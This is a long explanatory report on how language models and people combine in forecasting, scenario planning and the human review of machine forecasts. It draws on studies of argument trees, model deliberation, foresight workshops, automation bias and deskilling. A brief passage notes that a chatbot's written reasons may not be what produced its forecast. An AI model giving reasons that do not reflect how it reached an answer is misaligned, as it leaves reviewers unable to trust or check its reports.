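Scores improved in three of the four debates. Irwin and colleagues report that the overall score improved by 6%, from 0.217 to 0.2039. But 0.2039 doesn't match the plain average of their four results, which would be an improvement of little more than 1%. They also report an average improvement of 33%, which doesn't follow from these scores either.

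The arguments may have contributed little to even the small gain. The researchers set each proposal to the average of the forecasts made around that time, so rejecting forecasts far from the proposal pulled people towards the average. This can improve their scores even if the arguments are weak.

*Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses a looser test. It calculates the strength that a person's votes imply for the forecast and checks whether that strength is on the same side of a chosen threshold as the person's own probability. In one example, a forecaster rejects the only argument for an event and accepts the only argument against it, but still gives the event an 85% chance. With a neutral start, those votes imply a strength of 0.125.

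Dropping such forecasts consistently improved accuracy for both people and language models. But in an online experiment, users only partly followed the rule. Some may have been careless, while others may have had a reason that nobody had entered in the tree. It makes sense to ask for the missing reason before dropping the forecast, because it may be an objection the group needs to hear.

### When a language model writes the arguments

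Few organisations have enough people to write arguments for hundreds of questions. Freedman and colleagues use a language model instead. It writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then rates the strength of each, and DF-QuAD calculates the result from these ratings. A larger version adds an argument for and against each of the first two arguments.

In one example, the system wrongly judged a claim to be false. A user noticed that the attacking argument was fallacious and cut its strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true.

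The researchers tested the system on checking facts, not on forecasting. They used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. These are the results for the model GPT-4o mini with two arguments per claim:

| Method | Common misconceptions | Strategic reasoning | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, without a tree | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| Arguments, starting from the model's own confidence | 81% | 74% | 71% |
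| Arguments, starting from 0.5 | 74% | 66% | 62% |

Testing on 500 claims is not enough to tell whether the first two methods differ in accuracy. The third method, which relies only on the visible arguments, is between 5 and 10 percentage points less accurate than step-by-step reasoning. The second avoids that loss by starting from the model's own confidence in the claim, but no argument in the tree explains that confidence, so a challenger can dispute the arguments and still not know why the claim started at 0.8.

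A more serious problem is that the reasons a chatbot gives for a forecast may not be what produced the number. Freedman and colleagues point out that a model's written steps and its final answer need not follow from each other. A challenger could refute every stated reason and still get the same forecast. In an argument tree, the reasons do determine the result once the starting strengths are fixed. But the model still chooses those strengths, for reasons that are just as obscure.

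An organisation can check whether a particular source matters by running the bot several times with it and several times without it. If repeated forecasts typically vary by 5 points, the difference between one run with the source and one without varies by about 7 points through chance alone. With ten runs of each, the difference between the averages varies by about 2 points. Ten extra runs cost little, and they give someone disputing the forecast better evidence than an explanation does.

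*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) applies argument trees to forecasting, with up to three AI agents per question. One agent writes arguments from the language model's own knowledge, another takes them directly from retrieved documents, and the third uses retrieved documents to write new ones. Software then merges the agents' trees by grouping similar arguments that support or attack the same point, and gives each group the average or the highest of its members' strengths.

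Merging repeated arguments matters because DF-QuAD counts each repeat as new evidence. If the contractor's schedule also appears in a newspaper, and each version supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, their combined strength is 0.84 and the forecast rises from 0.65 to 0.77. Merging the two versions returns the forecast to 0.65.

The merged tree also shows where the agents disagree. In an example from the paper, applying DF-QuAD to the two agents' separate trees gives 0.80 and 0.29. Averaging these results would give 0.55, whereas merging the trees gives 0.66. More usefully, a person checking the forecast can see which objection to research first, because both trees contain much the same objection but one agent gives it a strength of 0.2 and the other 0.7.

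Gorur and colleagues tested combinations of these agents on two forecasting datasets, using six language models. They found that combining agents can improve accuracy, especially with three agents. But the agents in these tests disputed the forecast with one another, so the result doesn't show that people's objections would improve the forecast. The same research group's *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive version of the argument-writing system, which could make that easier to test.

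### Delphi rounds, challengers and swarms

People also need a procedure for disputing a forecast. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior analyst to disagree with a director, and the first round gives the organisation separate estimates to pool.

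The drawbacks are that each round may take days, and that whoever writes the summary can leave out an objection, so the other participants never see it. Participants may also move towards the median without reading the reasons, so they can agree in the final round even if nobody has answered the objections.

A named challenger is much faster. The organisation assigns one person to look for faults in a forecast, perhaps for an hour, which guarantees that somebody looks even when everyone agrees. But colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to object. The challenger, like an AI assistant asked for counterarguments, should be free to report finding nothing, and the organisation should score the forecasts made before and after each challenge.

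Live conversation becomes less effective in groups of more than about four to seven people, according to Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*. They work for Unanimous AI, whose Thinkscape platform aims to solve this by dividing a large group into small ones and using AI agents to carry arguments between them, a method the company calls a conversational swarm. An objection from one small group can then reach hundreds of people without all of them talking at once. The agents choose what to pass on, much as the editor of a Delphi summary does, so participants should be able to read the original messages.

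The evidence for swarms comes largely from the company's staff, in some cases with a co-author from Carnegie Mellon University. In one of these joint studies, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 people chose fantasy football players over 11 weeks. The swarm did better than 66% of the people who answered a survey (p = 0.020). Pooling the survey answers might also have beaten most individuals, so the comparison doesn't show that the conversation helped.

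A newer experiment tested AI agents that supply information instead of relaying arguments. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) gave teams these agents in half the trials of a forecasting task. The agents followed the conversation, looked for gaps in the team's information and shared what they found.

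The researchers conclude that the agents can significantly improve accuracy, but they limit this to people with some existing forecasting skill. They, too, were mostly testing their own company's technology.

### When discussion makes forecasts more accurate

The Good Judgment Project's teams are good evidence that discussion can help human forecasters. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) recounts similar results from experiments with simpler questions, such as how many countries are in the Southern Hemisphere. The average of several small groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of a large crowd's separate answers. But discussion does not reliably help, since other studies have found that people go along with the group and become less accurate.

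Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the procedure with three small language models from different companies. The models first answered separately, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. In one test, they forecast a total of 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup, making forecasts before each round. The agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of the separate ones for 31 of the 44 results (p = 0.0016).

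The agreed forecasts were also statistically indistinguishable from prices on Polymarket, even though the models had no access to current news. This isn't strong evidence that the models matched the market, because there were only 44 results and the favourite won 35 of them. Google's model alone beat the group. The researchers reply that nobody could have known this in advance, since a different model did best at judging research papers. That is a good argument for discussion when an organisation has no track record to use, but a weaker one when it knows which forecaster is best.

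In another of their tests, models estimated the number of disks in a jar. The estimates improved when the models were shown each other's numbers, and improved more when they exchanged messages. If this also holds for people, a Delphi summary should include reasons as well as the median.

The 2025 study *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* used a procedure close to a two-round Delphi. Three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When the three models were different from one another and had the same information, their log loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell from 0.501 to 0.481. This is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

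The result has a p-value of 0.017, but it was one of four comparisons, and a standard correction for that would require a value below 0.0125. The World Cup experiment makes the finding more credible because it showed a similar benefit with different questions and models.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' tests with the disks and the research papers support the earlier finding that copies of one model gain nothing from discussion. In the Metaculus study, the copies' forecasts became slightly worse after discussion, but this could easily be due to chance. An organisation that wants an AI to challenge a forecast should therefore use a different model from the one that made it.

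It is less clear whether the models should also have different information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) notes that research on existing forecasting systems hasn't covered how to distribute evidence among deliberating models. But in the Metaculus study, discussion improved forecasts by about the same amount whether the models had the same or different information. The extra information hadn't made the separate forecasts significantly more accurate, so there may have been little worth sharing.

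All of these discussions were between participants of equal standing who had no published number to defend. An official who has already announced 65% may be much less willing to change it. The organisation can reduce this problem by having different models discuss a draft forecast, which takes minutes, and by inviting people to object before it is published. People can then concentrate on information the models didn't have, such as the contractor's new schedule.

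## Using AI in scenario work and long-range foresight

Nobody can compute a Brier score for a set of scenarios. For example, a city that imagines four versions of its recycling system in 2045 has to choose a sorting plant this decade, long before it learns which version came closest. According to the futures guide from APS Reform (2024), an Australian government programme, the purpose of such work is to inform present-day decisions. A scenario that never happens can therefore still be a success if it led the city to buy a plant that handles more than one kind of waste.

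Without a score, organisations have to judge scenarios in other ways, all of which can mislead them:

- **Range.** Four scenarios that all assume people will recycle more are a narrow set, however different the stories sound.
- **Plausibility.** People tend to find familiar stories plausible, so insisting on plausibility can reduce the range.
- **Use in decisions.** Officials may cite a scenario in support of a plan they had already chosen.
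- **Ownership.** This is the participants' sense that the scenarios are theirs. Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, note that decision-makers who feel no ownership are unlikely to act on the results. But a group can also feel ownership of a poor scenario.

### From framing to choice

AI can contribute to every step of scenario work. The table shows a sensible division of labour.

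| Step | What AI can do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Suggest topics and affected groups that the question leaves out | The question, the time horizon and who takes part |
| Scanning | Collect documents, summarise them and group them into trends | Checking sources and adding what nobody has written down |
| Drafting | Turn a set of trends into a story | Choosing the trends and checking each claimed cause |
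| Interpretation | List knock-on effects and raise objections | Deciding what the story means for the organisation |
| Choice | Compare how each option performs in each scenario | Picking an option and answering for it |

Mistakes in scanning are especially hard to notice, because anything the software drops never reaches the later steps. Foresight teams look for weak signals, which are early, isolated signs of change, such as one town's experiment with paying people for old batteries. Software that groups 500 articles by similarity may put that article in a large cluster about battery prices, or discard it as noise. Reading a random sample of the discarded articles is an easy safeguard. If 5% of them matter, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

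In the last step, called wind-tunnelling, practitioners test each option against every scenario. Suppose one sorting plant works tolerably in all four futures, while another works very well in two and fails in the others. AI can fill in the comparison, but it can't calculate which plant has the higher expected value, because the scenarios have no probabilities. The choice depends on how much risk of failure the city will accept.

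The city can still turn parts of a scenario into forecasts. If one scenario depends on expensive electricity, people and bots can forecast its 2028 price, and the city will know the actual price early enough to score their forecasts.

### What practitioners use AI for

In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners from 55 countries. About two-thirds already used AI in their work, according to the Forum's white paper *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Of these users, 69% applied it to trend analysis, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to scanning, which is roughly 40–46% of everyone surveyed. The Forum's online article, *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*, presents the 60–69% range as a share of all participants, but the white paper's chart covers only AI users.

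The white paper describes three levels of AI use. Most practitioners are at the first, where they use AI to gather and summarise material, which speeds up their work by about 10–15%. At the second, practitioners also use it to suggest scenarios and test their ideas. At the third, which is very rare, they build customised tools into the whole process, sometimes including AI agents that collect and analyse signals automatically.

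The table shows how often AI users mentioned each benefit and concern.

| Benefit | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 39% | Unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output | 30% |
| Processing data | 17% | Hidden sources and reasoning | 12% |
| New ideas | 12% | Biased or limited data | 10% |
| Developing scenarios | 10% | Organisational and ethical issues | 10% |
| Better quality and scope | 7% | Difficulty of using the tools well | 10% |
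| Help for beginners | 4% | | |

Practitioners mentioned speed far more often than range or wider participation. Only 27% of AI users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for AI.

These figures don't describe the whole profession. The respondents came from three networks, run by the Forum, the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. The white paper doesn't report how many people received the survey or how many respondents came from each sector. So its finding that 93% of private-sector respondents felt they had the relevant skills, compared with 53% in the public sector, may be based on a small number of people.

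The white paper also concludes that experience makes people see AI as more useful. Among users, 43% called it highly useful or essential, compared with 16% of non-users. But people who tried AI and found it useless have probably stopped using it, which would produce the same gap. The time savings are the practitioners' own estimates.

### Ownership in the Borås workshop

In many scenario projects, participants choose the important trends and experts then write the scenarios without them, so participants never see how their choices became a story. Persson and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RISE, tried to involve participants more closely in a project on the future of recycling in the Swedish city of Borås.

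Ten managers from the city's energy and environmental company spent a day on the exercise. They began by discussing two scenarios that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Two groups then each built a new scenario from a table of seven themes, such as product design and energy. Each theme had two or three possible directions, giving 288 combinations. A facilitator entered each group's choices into ChatGPT while the managers listened to a presentation, and the groups then discussed and revised the drafts.

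The managers decided what went into the prompts, but ChatGPT supplied many of the consequences. Two of the day's four scenarios put producers and private companies in charge of most waste. In one, ChatGPT wrote that companies now treated waste as a critical resource and designed products that were easier to recycle. In the other, it wrote that private management had caused poor coordination. The other trends in the prompts differed, which may explain the contrast, but nobody in the workshop had chosen either consequence. Some managers noticed that ChatGPT treated a trend as good when they thought it was bad, which led to a useful discussion.

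The AI wasn't responsible for every gap. The two groups' scenarios went in the same direction on four of the seven themes. The table included an option that made individuals responsible for most waste, but people had left it out of all four scenarios before ChatGPT began writing.

Six managers answered a survey in the following weeks. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings were 3.8 for how much creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it, 4.3 for the value ChatGPT had added and 3.5 for the clarity of the method. Only three of the six thought that a scenario they had helped create captured the future best, so the exercise hadn't made everyone favour their own work.

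The workshop can't show that AI increased ownership, because there was no comparison workshop without it. The managers might have felt the same after choosing the trends and having a person write the story. One manager remembered the scenarios "a bit, but not much" and still rated ownership 4. Persson and colleagues accept that this was effectively a pilot and recommend larger studies that compare AI with other methods.

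### What a 60% saving covers

The estimated time savings were much larger in a government pilot by Picavet and colleagues than in the survey. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from the Queensland University of Technology, reports that using language models cut staff hours by 60–70% and the cost of delivering scenarios by about 60%. The team produced eight scenarios instead of the traditional four. Software that merged passages with the same meaning reduced the manual work of extracting information by 95.2%.

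The summary gives no baseline for these figures. If staff did the same exercise with and without AI, the saving is fairly convincing. If the researchers compared the pilot with an estimate or an older project, part of the saving could come from differences in topic, staff or the amount of consultancy.

QUT lists the staff savings under preparation, data collection, analysis and synthesis, which may not include the time officials spend discussing the results. If those four stages take 70% of a project's hours, cutting them by 65% would save about 45% of the total. Producing more scenarios can also lengthen the discussion. If a group needs 90 minutes for each scenario, eight scenarios take twelve hours, compared with six hours for four, and the group may discuss them less carefully to save time.

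Doubling the number of scenarios doesn't necessarily double their range. QUT presents the extra scenarios as adding diversity and depth, but the summary includes no measure of how much they differed or whether they changed a decision.

Cheap scenarios can be valuable when the alternative is no foresight at all. OECD OPSI's *Instant Scenarios*, a blog post in favour of faster methods, compares adopting them to buying a microwave oven without throwing away the pots and pans. A small council with no foresight budget might reasonably settle for cheap scenarios, but a national government that is replacing months of consultation with them needs to know what it would lose.

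### How wide is the range?

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called the Futures Wheel to compare AI with people. Participants write an event or invention in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next. They ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds.

The researchers applied it to four AI products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people seeking assisted death with providers. Six AI agents running on the language model GPT-4.1 mini worked through the wheel separately. The researchers gave each agent a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, because in a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks rather than benefits. They ran the process 30 times for each product.

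They also recruited 84 people online, who worked individually. Only some could ask an AI for suggestions. Software then removed duplicates from everyone's lists.

| Who did the exercise | Distinct risks per product |
|---|---|
| Six AI agents, average run | 27–47 |
| 24 experts without AI | 7–17 |
| 24 laypeople without AI | 14–20 |
| 18 experts with AI | 23–32 |
| 18 laypeople with AI | 13–23 |

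Separate panels of experts rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning their effects could spread through society, while seven senior specialists put the share at about 75%. The share was usually much lower for risks written by people, even when those people had AI help. But the agents' instructions included a definition of systemic consequences, and the raters saw a similar definition, so the agents' high score partly reflects how well they followed instructions.

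The counts probably exaggerate the agents' range too. The published list of 27 risks for the toy includes declining critical thinking, underdeveloped analytical skills and poor critical reasoning as three separate risks. In one test, the software removed only two of 27 risks. Repeating the whole process produced few new risks or benefits after about 20 runs.

The risks the agents identified were mostly social or legal, and none concerned the environment. Two other models the researchers tried, including one from a different company, also produced almost no environmental consequences, so switching models may not fix a blind spot. The prompt may be part of the cause, since all three models received the same one. People working without AI also had blind spots, identifying no political or economic risks.

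The seven specialists added 19 risks to the agents' lists. One was that a report of abuse that a child made only to the toy might never reach a school or the police. Others included a grey market in drugs for assisted dying and electronic waste from discarded toys. An organisation that used only the agents' list could miss risks like these. But the specialists described that list as broad and liked not having to start from a blank page.

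AI assistance seems to have widened the range of risks that experts identified, since 18 experts with AI found more distinct risks than 24 without it. Laypeople's totals hardly changed. The risks listed by people with AI were still less systemic than those listed by the AI agents, but more risks or more systemic ones don't automatically make better foresight. Raters considered the human-generated risks more likely and more severe, though less original.

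### The dispute over narrowing

Sarah Pink, an anthropologist who studies how people imagine the future, is concerned about the effects of organisations depending on AI to do this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Futures Turn*, Pink (2025) describes AI as an "anticipatory infrastructure" through which international organisations imagine both possible futures and possible ways of studying them. Such an infrastructure can make some futures and methods easier to consider and leave others unexplored. Pink connects this to a growing market for knowledge about the future, in which suppliers promise faster foresight on a larger scale.

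In *AI & The Oracle*, Welisch and Basra (2026) also criticise AI's deterministic tendencies and the way it shapes people's understanding of the world. They compare modern scenario planning with the Delphic oracle and tarot cards to challenge the idea that futures methods are purely rational. In their account, the human practitioner should take the oracle's role, interpreting the material critically and negotiating its meaning with others, so a manager who only approves a finished AI scenario isn't filling that role.

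Part of this criticism is that AI leaves out some futures. Persson and colleagues also worry that models trained on existing text may miss what is new. The other part is that AI shapes the discussion before it starts. The agents' lists in the Futures Wheel study were full of phrases such as "regulatory fragmentation" and "market volatility". A group that starts from such a list may spend the day discussing regulation, even if it later adds the case of the child who reports abuse to a toy, and counting risks wouldn't reveal this effect.

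Defenders of AI reply that organisations already have narrow views. James Balzer, a policy practitioner, argues in *AI and Futures in Oceania* that language models can help decision-makers see past their institutions' blind spots. The gap in the Borås scenarios shows that people can overlook a future even when it is printed in front of them. Pink doesn't oppose every use of AI, and describes research participants using it to engage critically with dominant visions of the future.

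Draeger and Bevolo go further and propose using AI's factual errors as a source of ideas. Practitioners would separate the errors from the usable material, then imagine each error was true and explore what would follow. If a model invented a law requiring deposits on all electronics, for instance, a recycling team could ask how its plans would change. Draeger and Bevolo haven't tested the process. A team that tried it would have to label the invented law so that nobody later cited it as fact.

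The claim that AI brings in more participants has less support. Lower costs might let a small council run its first scenario project. But a council that saves 60% could spend the money on workshops in more neighbourhoods or cancel the workshops altogether. Cancelling them would lose the knowledge of daily life that top-down futures research fails to capture, according to the introduction to an interview with Pink in FARSIGHT.

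### Evidence that would settle it

Both sides could be right about range, because AI may widen each group's view while making the groups' views more alike. Imagine five ministries that each list 20 possible changes without AI, for a total of 60 distinct changes. With AI, each lists 30, but the lists overlap so much that the total falls to 45. Each ministry would see its own range grow, even though the government as a whole was considering fewer changes. A shared model can also make numerical forecasts more alike, but people can eventually check those against outcomes to see whether the agreement was justified.

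A good experiment would therefore measure how much the groups' lists overlap as well as how long each list is. It would randomly assign groups to work without AI, to see AI suggestions at the start, or to see them only after making their own list. Comparing the last two conditions would test whether seeing AI suggestions first shapes the discussion. Raters who don't know which condition produced each list would need to merge duplicates and rate each item's plausibility, and some of these raters should come from the communities the scenarios describe.

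Such an experiment would need many groups, because researchers can't count people in the same workshop as separate results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two conditions, they would need about 17 groups in each condition. With ten people per group, that is 340 people in total. Detecting a difference half as large would take nearly 1,300 people.

The researchers would also have to follow the groups for a year or more. They could ask participants what they remember and whether they still consider the scenarios their own, and check budgets and plans for decisions that changed because of the scenarios. If AI-assisted groups produced longer lists but changed no more decisions than the other groups, the extra range would have had little practical value.

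In the meantime, groups can follow the same order as forecasters and make their own list before anyone opens the AI's. Recording who or what suggested each item takes little extra work and lets the organisation see later whether the scenarios came mainly from its people or the model.

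## Checking that human judgement still affects the result

An official who has two hours a week to approve 400 machine forecasts can spend 18 seconds on each, which is enough to read the question and the number but not to look at any evidence. If the official approves all 400, the records will show complete human oversight, but nobody could tell from them whether the official would have noticed a mistake.

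### How oversight becomes nominal

More time would help, but it wouldn't remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two forms. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, such as when an analyst never looks into a dam because the model didn't flag it. They make commission errors when they follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence, such as when an analyst reads that a union has voted to strike and still enters the bot's 10% forecast. Experts make these errors too, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

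A reviewer may also notice a mistake and be unable to do anything about it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats four requirements from earlier research: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the forecast, see enough to judge it, be in a fit state to act on that judgement, and want to prevent the harm that the review is meant to guard against. The official with 18 seconds per forecast lacks epistemic access, however conscientious they are. A junior analyst who needs a director's permission to hold back a forecast may lack causal power.

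### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can satisfy the first kind by having someone approve the output without reviewing it. The other two kinds set a higher standard, but Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require.

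People sometimes trust an algorithm too much and sometimes override it when they shouldn't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which may be harder than making their own.

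Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it. He proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

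There are some good replies to the first part. Green acknowledges that staff using a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of its errors. Planners' changes improved demand forecasts on average at three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied. Researchers have since moved from studying whether oversight works to studying when it does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) looks for conditions in the system's design, the overseer and the working environment that help or hinder oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that effective oversight must reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

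These replies weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they support Green's demand for evidence. An organisation can't infer from the Allegheny result that its own reviewers will catch errors in election forecasts, so it has to test whether they do.

### Blame without control

Nominal oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

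One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled so severely that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

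Elish doesn't claim this always happens. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the software and sued the manufacturer. Investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became public, and the technicians couldn't see the fault.

Experiments on blame give mixed results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI rather than another human. But *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that people blamed humans and AI to a similar degree for the same work on bail decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites two studies of automated driving with opposite results. People don't always blame the human more, but Elish's argument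 doesn't require them to, because an operator can get only half the blame and still get far more than their control over the outcome justifies.

Forecast reviewers can easily end up in this position. If an agency tells the public that an expert approves every forecast, people will reasonably ask the expert why a bad one got through. The agency should therefore record how many forecasts each reviewer had to check, what they could see and whether they could delay publication. It should also name whoever set those conditions.

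### How far people move towards the machine

The simplest measure of the machine's influence on a person is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (machine − first)

If an analyst first says 0.40, sees the machine's forecast of 0.70 and changes hers to 0.64, the weight is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, meaning she moved 80% of the way to the machine's forecast. A weight of 0 means she ignored it, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. Averaging her 0.64 with the machine's 0.70 would leave only 10% of the weight on her original estimate.

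The measure is unreliable when the two forecasts start close together. Someone who moves from 0.68 to 0.75 after seeing the machine's 0.70 has a weight of 3.5, probably because of something other than the machine. One such case can distort a plain average. A better average makes cases with larger gaps count more. It multiplies each person's move by the gap between their first estimate and the machine's, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared gaps.

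Whether a weight of 0.8 is too high or too low depends on the best weight for the machine in a pooling formula, calculated from the same first estimates. If the best weight is 0.5, a person who always moves 80% of the way to the machine's forecast relies on it too much. With a typical disagreement of 20 percentage points, this worsens the Brier score by 0.04 × 0.3² = 0.0036.

But people may move a different fraction of the way toward the machine's forecast on each question, and the average may not show whether they moved on the right ones. In this invented example, an analyst starts at 0.40 on two questions and the machine's forecast is 0.70 on both. Only the first event happens.

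| Final forecasts | Average weight of advice | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.2525 |
| 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.425 |

The middle row shows what a fixed-weight formula would produce. An analyst who beats that formula over many questions can tell when to trust the machine. If the analyst does worse, letting the formula combine the forecasts would give more accurate results.

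The weight of advice also doesn't measure any influence that comes before the first estimate. If analysts have already asked the same chatbot, their first estimates will be close to its forecast and they will have little room to move closer. A narrower spread in first estimates can be a warning sign. Suppose the standard deviation of five analysts' first estimates has fallen from 15 points to 4. If those estimates have also moved close to the machine's hidden forecasts without becoming more accurate, the analysts are probably copying something.

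### What an override rate can't show

The override rate, the share of machine forecasts that people change, is easy to count but nearly useless on its own. The table shows four invented teams that each review 200 yes-or-no forecasts.

| Machine's errors | Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors added | Machine's answer kept when right | Machine's answer kept when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 99% | 30% |
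| 60 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 97% | 93% |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 93% | 17% |
| 10 | 60 | 5 | 55 | 71% | 50% |

The first two teams both override 4% of forecasts, but one fixes most of a good machine's few errors while the other lets 56 of 60 errors through. The last two both override 30%, but one removes most of a bad machine's errors while the other raises the number of errors from 10 to 60. The last two columns show which teams review well, because good reviewers keep the machine's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

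A target for overrides can therefore do harm. Green reports that European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A team with a very good algorithm could meet that standard by overriding it when it is right, which would add errors.

"Right" and "wrong" are harder to define for probabilities, because the worse forecast can score better on a single question. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, the machine forecasts 60%, and the analyst first forecasts 80% but then switches to 60%. Each time the event happens, the analyst's first forecast scores better than the machine's, so judging one question at a time would make the analyst seem to have relied on the machine too much in most cases. On average, though, the machine's forecast would do better, with a Brier score of 0.24 against 0.28 for the analyst's first forecast.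 An organisation should therefore judge reliance by the average difference in score between the machine's original forecasts and the final ones, first across all questions and then across only those where people overrode the machine.

### Do people lose the skill?

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decay of an existing skill because the person has left the work to AI. If this happens to forecasters, their checks on the machine will become less useful just as the organisation comes to depend on the machine more. Evidence on forecasters themselves is hard to find. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* lists learning between people and machines among the field's significant gaps, so the nearest evidence comes from other work.

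The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues, is about colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect growths. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

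*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections, which differ a lot in strength. One is that the patients before and after weren't alike. But the share of men rose, and men in the study were more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall harder to explain. Another is that the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, though the interval was wide enough to allow for a change of almost half.

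Two problems are more serious. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. They also had no comparison centre without AI. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the season or a longer trend could therefore explain the fall.

Okumura and colleagues found the opposite. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about their work, they followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched procedures. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. This study was also observational, and its team included developers of the AI. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry but not an established effect.

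These medical findings apply only loosely to forecasting. Spotting a growth on a screen is a visual task that a doctor repeats many times a week. Forecasters search for evidence, find comparable past events and weigh them, and may wait months to learn whether they were right. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI help. A forecaster could similarly stop looking for local sources because a bot usually supplies enough news, but that is a guess. The slow feedback would at least make a decline harder to notice than in a clinic.

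Evidence about learners is more worrying. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students practised with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions and then scored 17% lower on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss. *Brainrot* (2026) reports a study of 52 novice programmers in which those with AI understood the concepts less well, especially if they used it passively. These learners may have failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one, and the same could happen to new forecasters if an organisation trains them on a bot's output.

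*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on how people use AI as well as on whether they have it. That is plausible, but we can't tell from Ming's pilot whether any of the styles of use in it preserves forecasting skill.

### A test routine

An organisation can check most of this with a few additions to its normal work.

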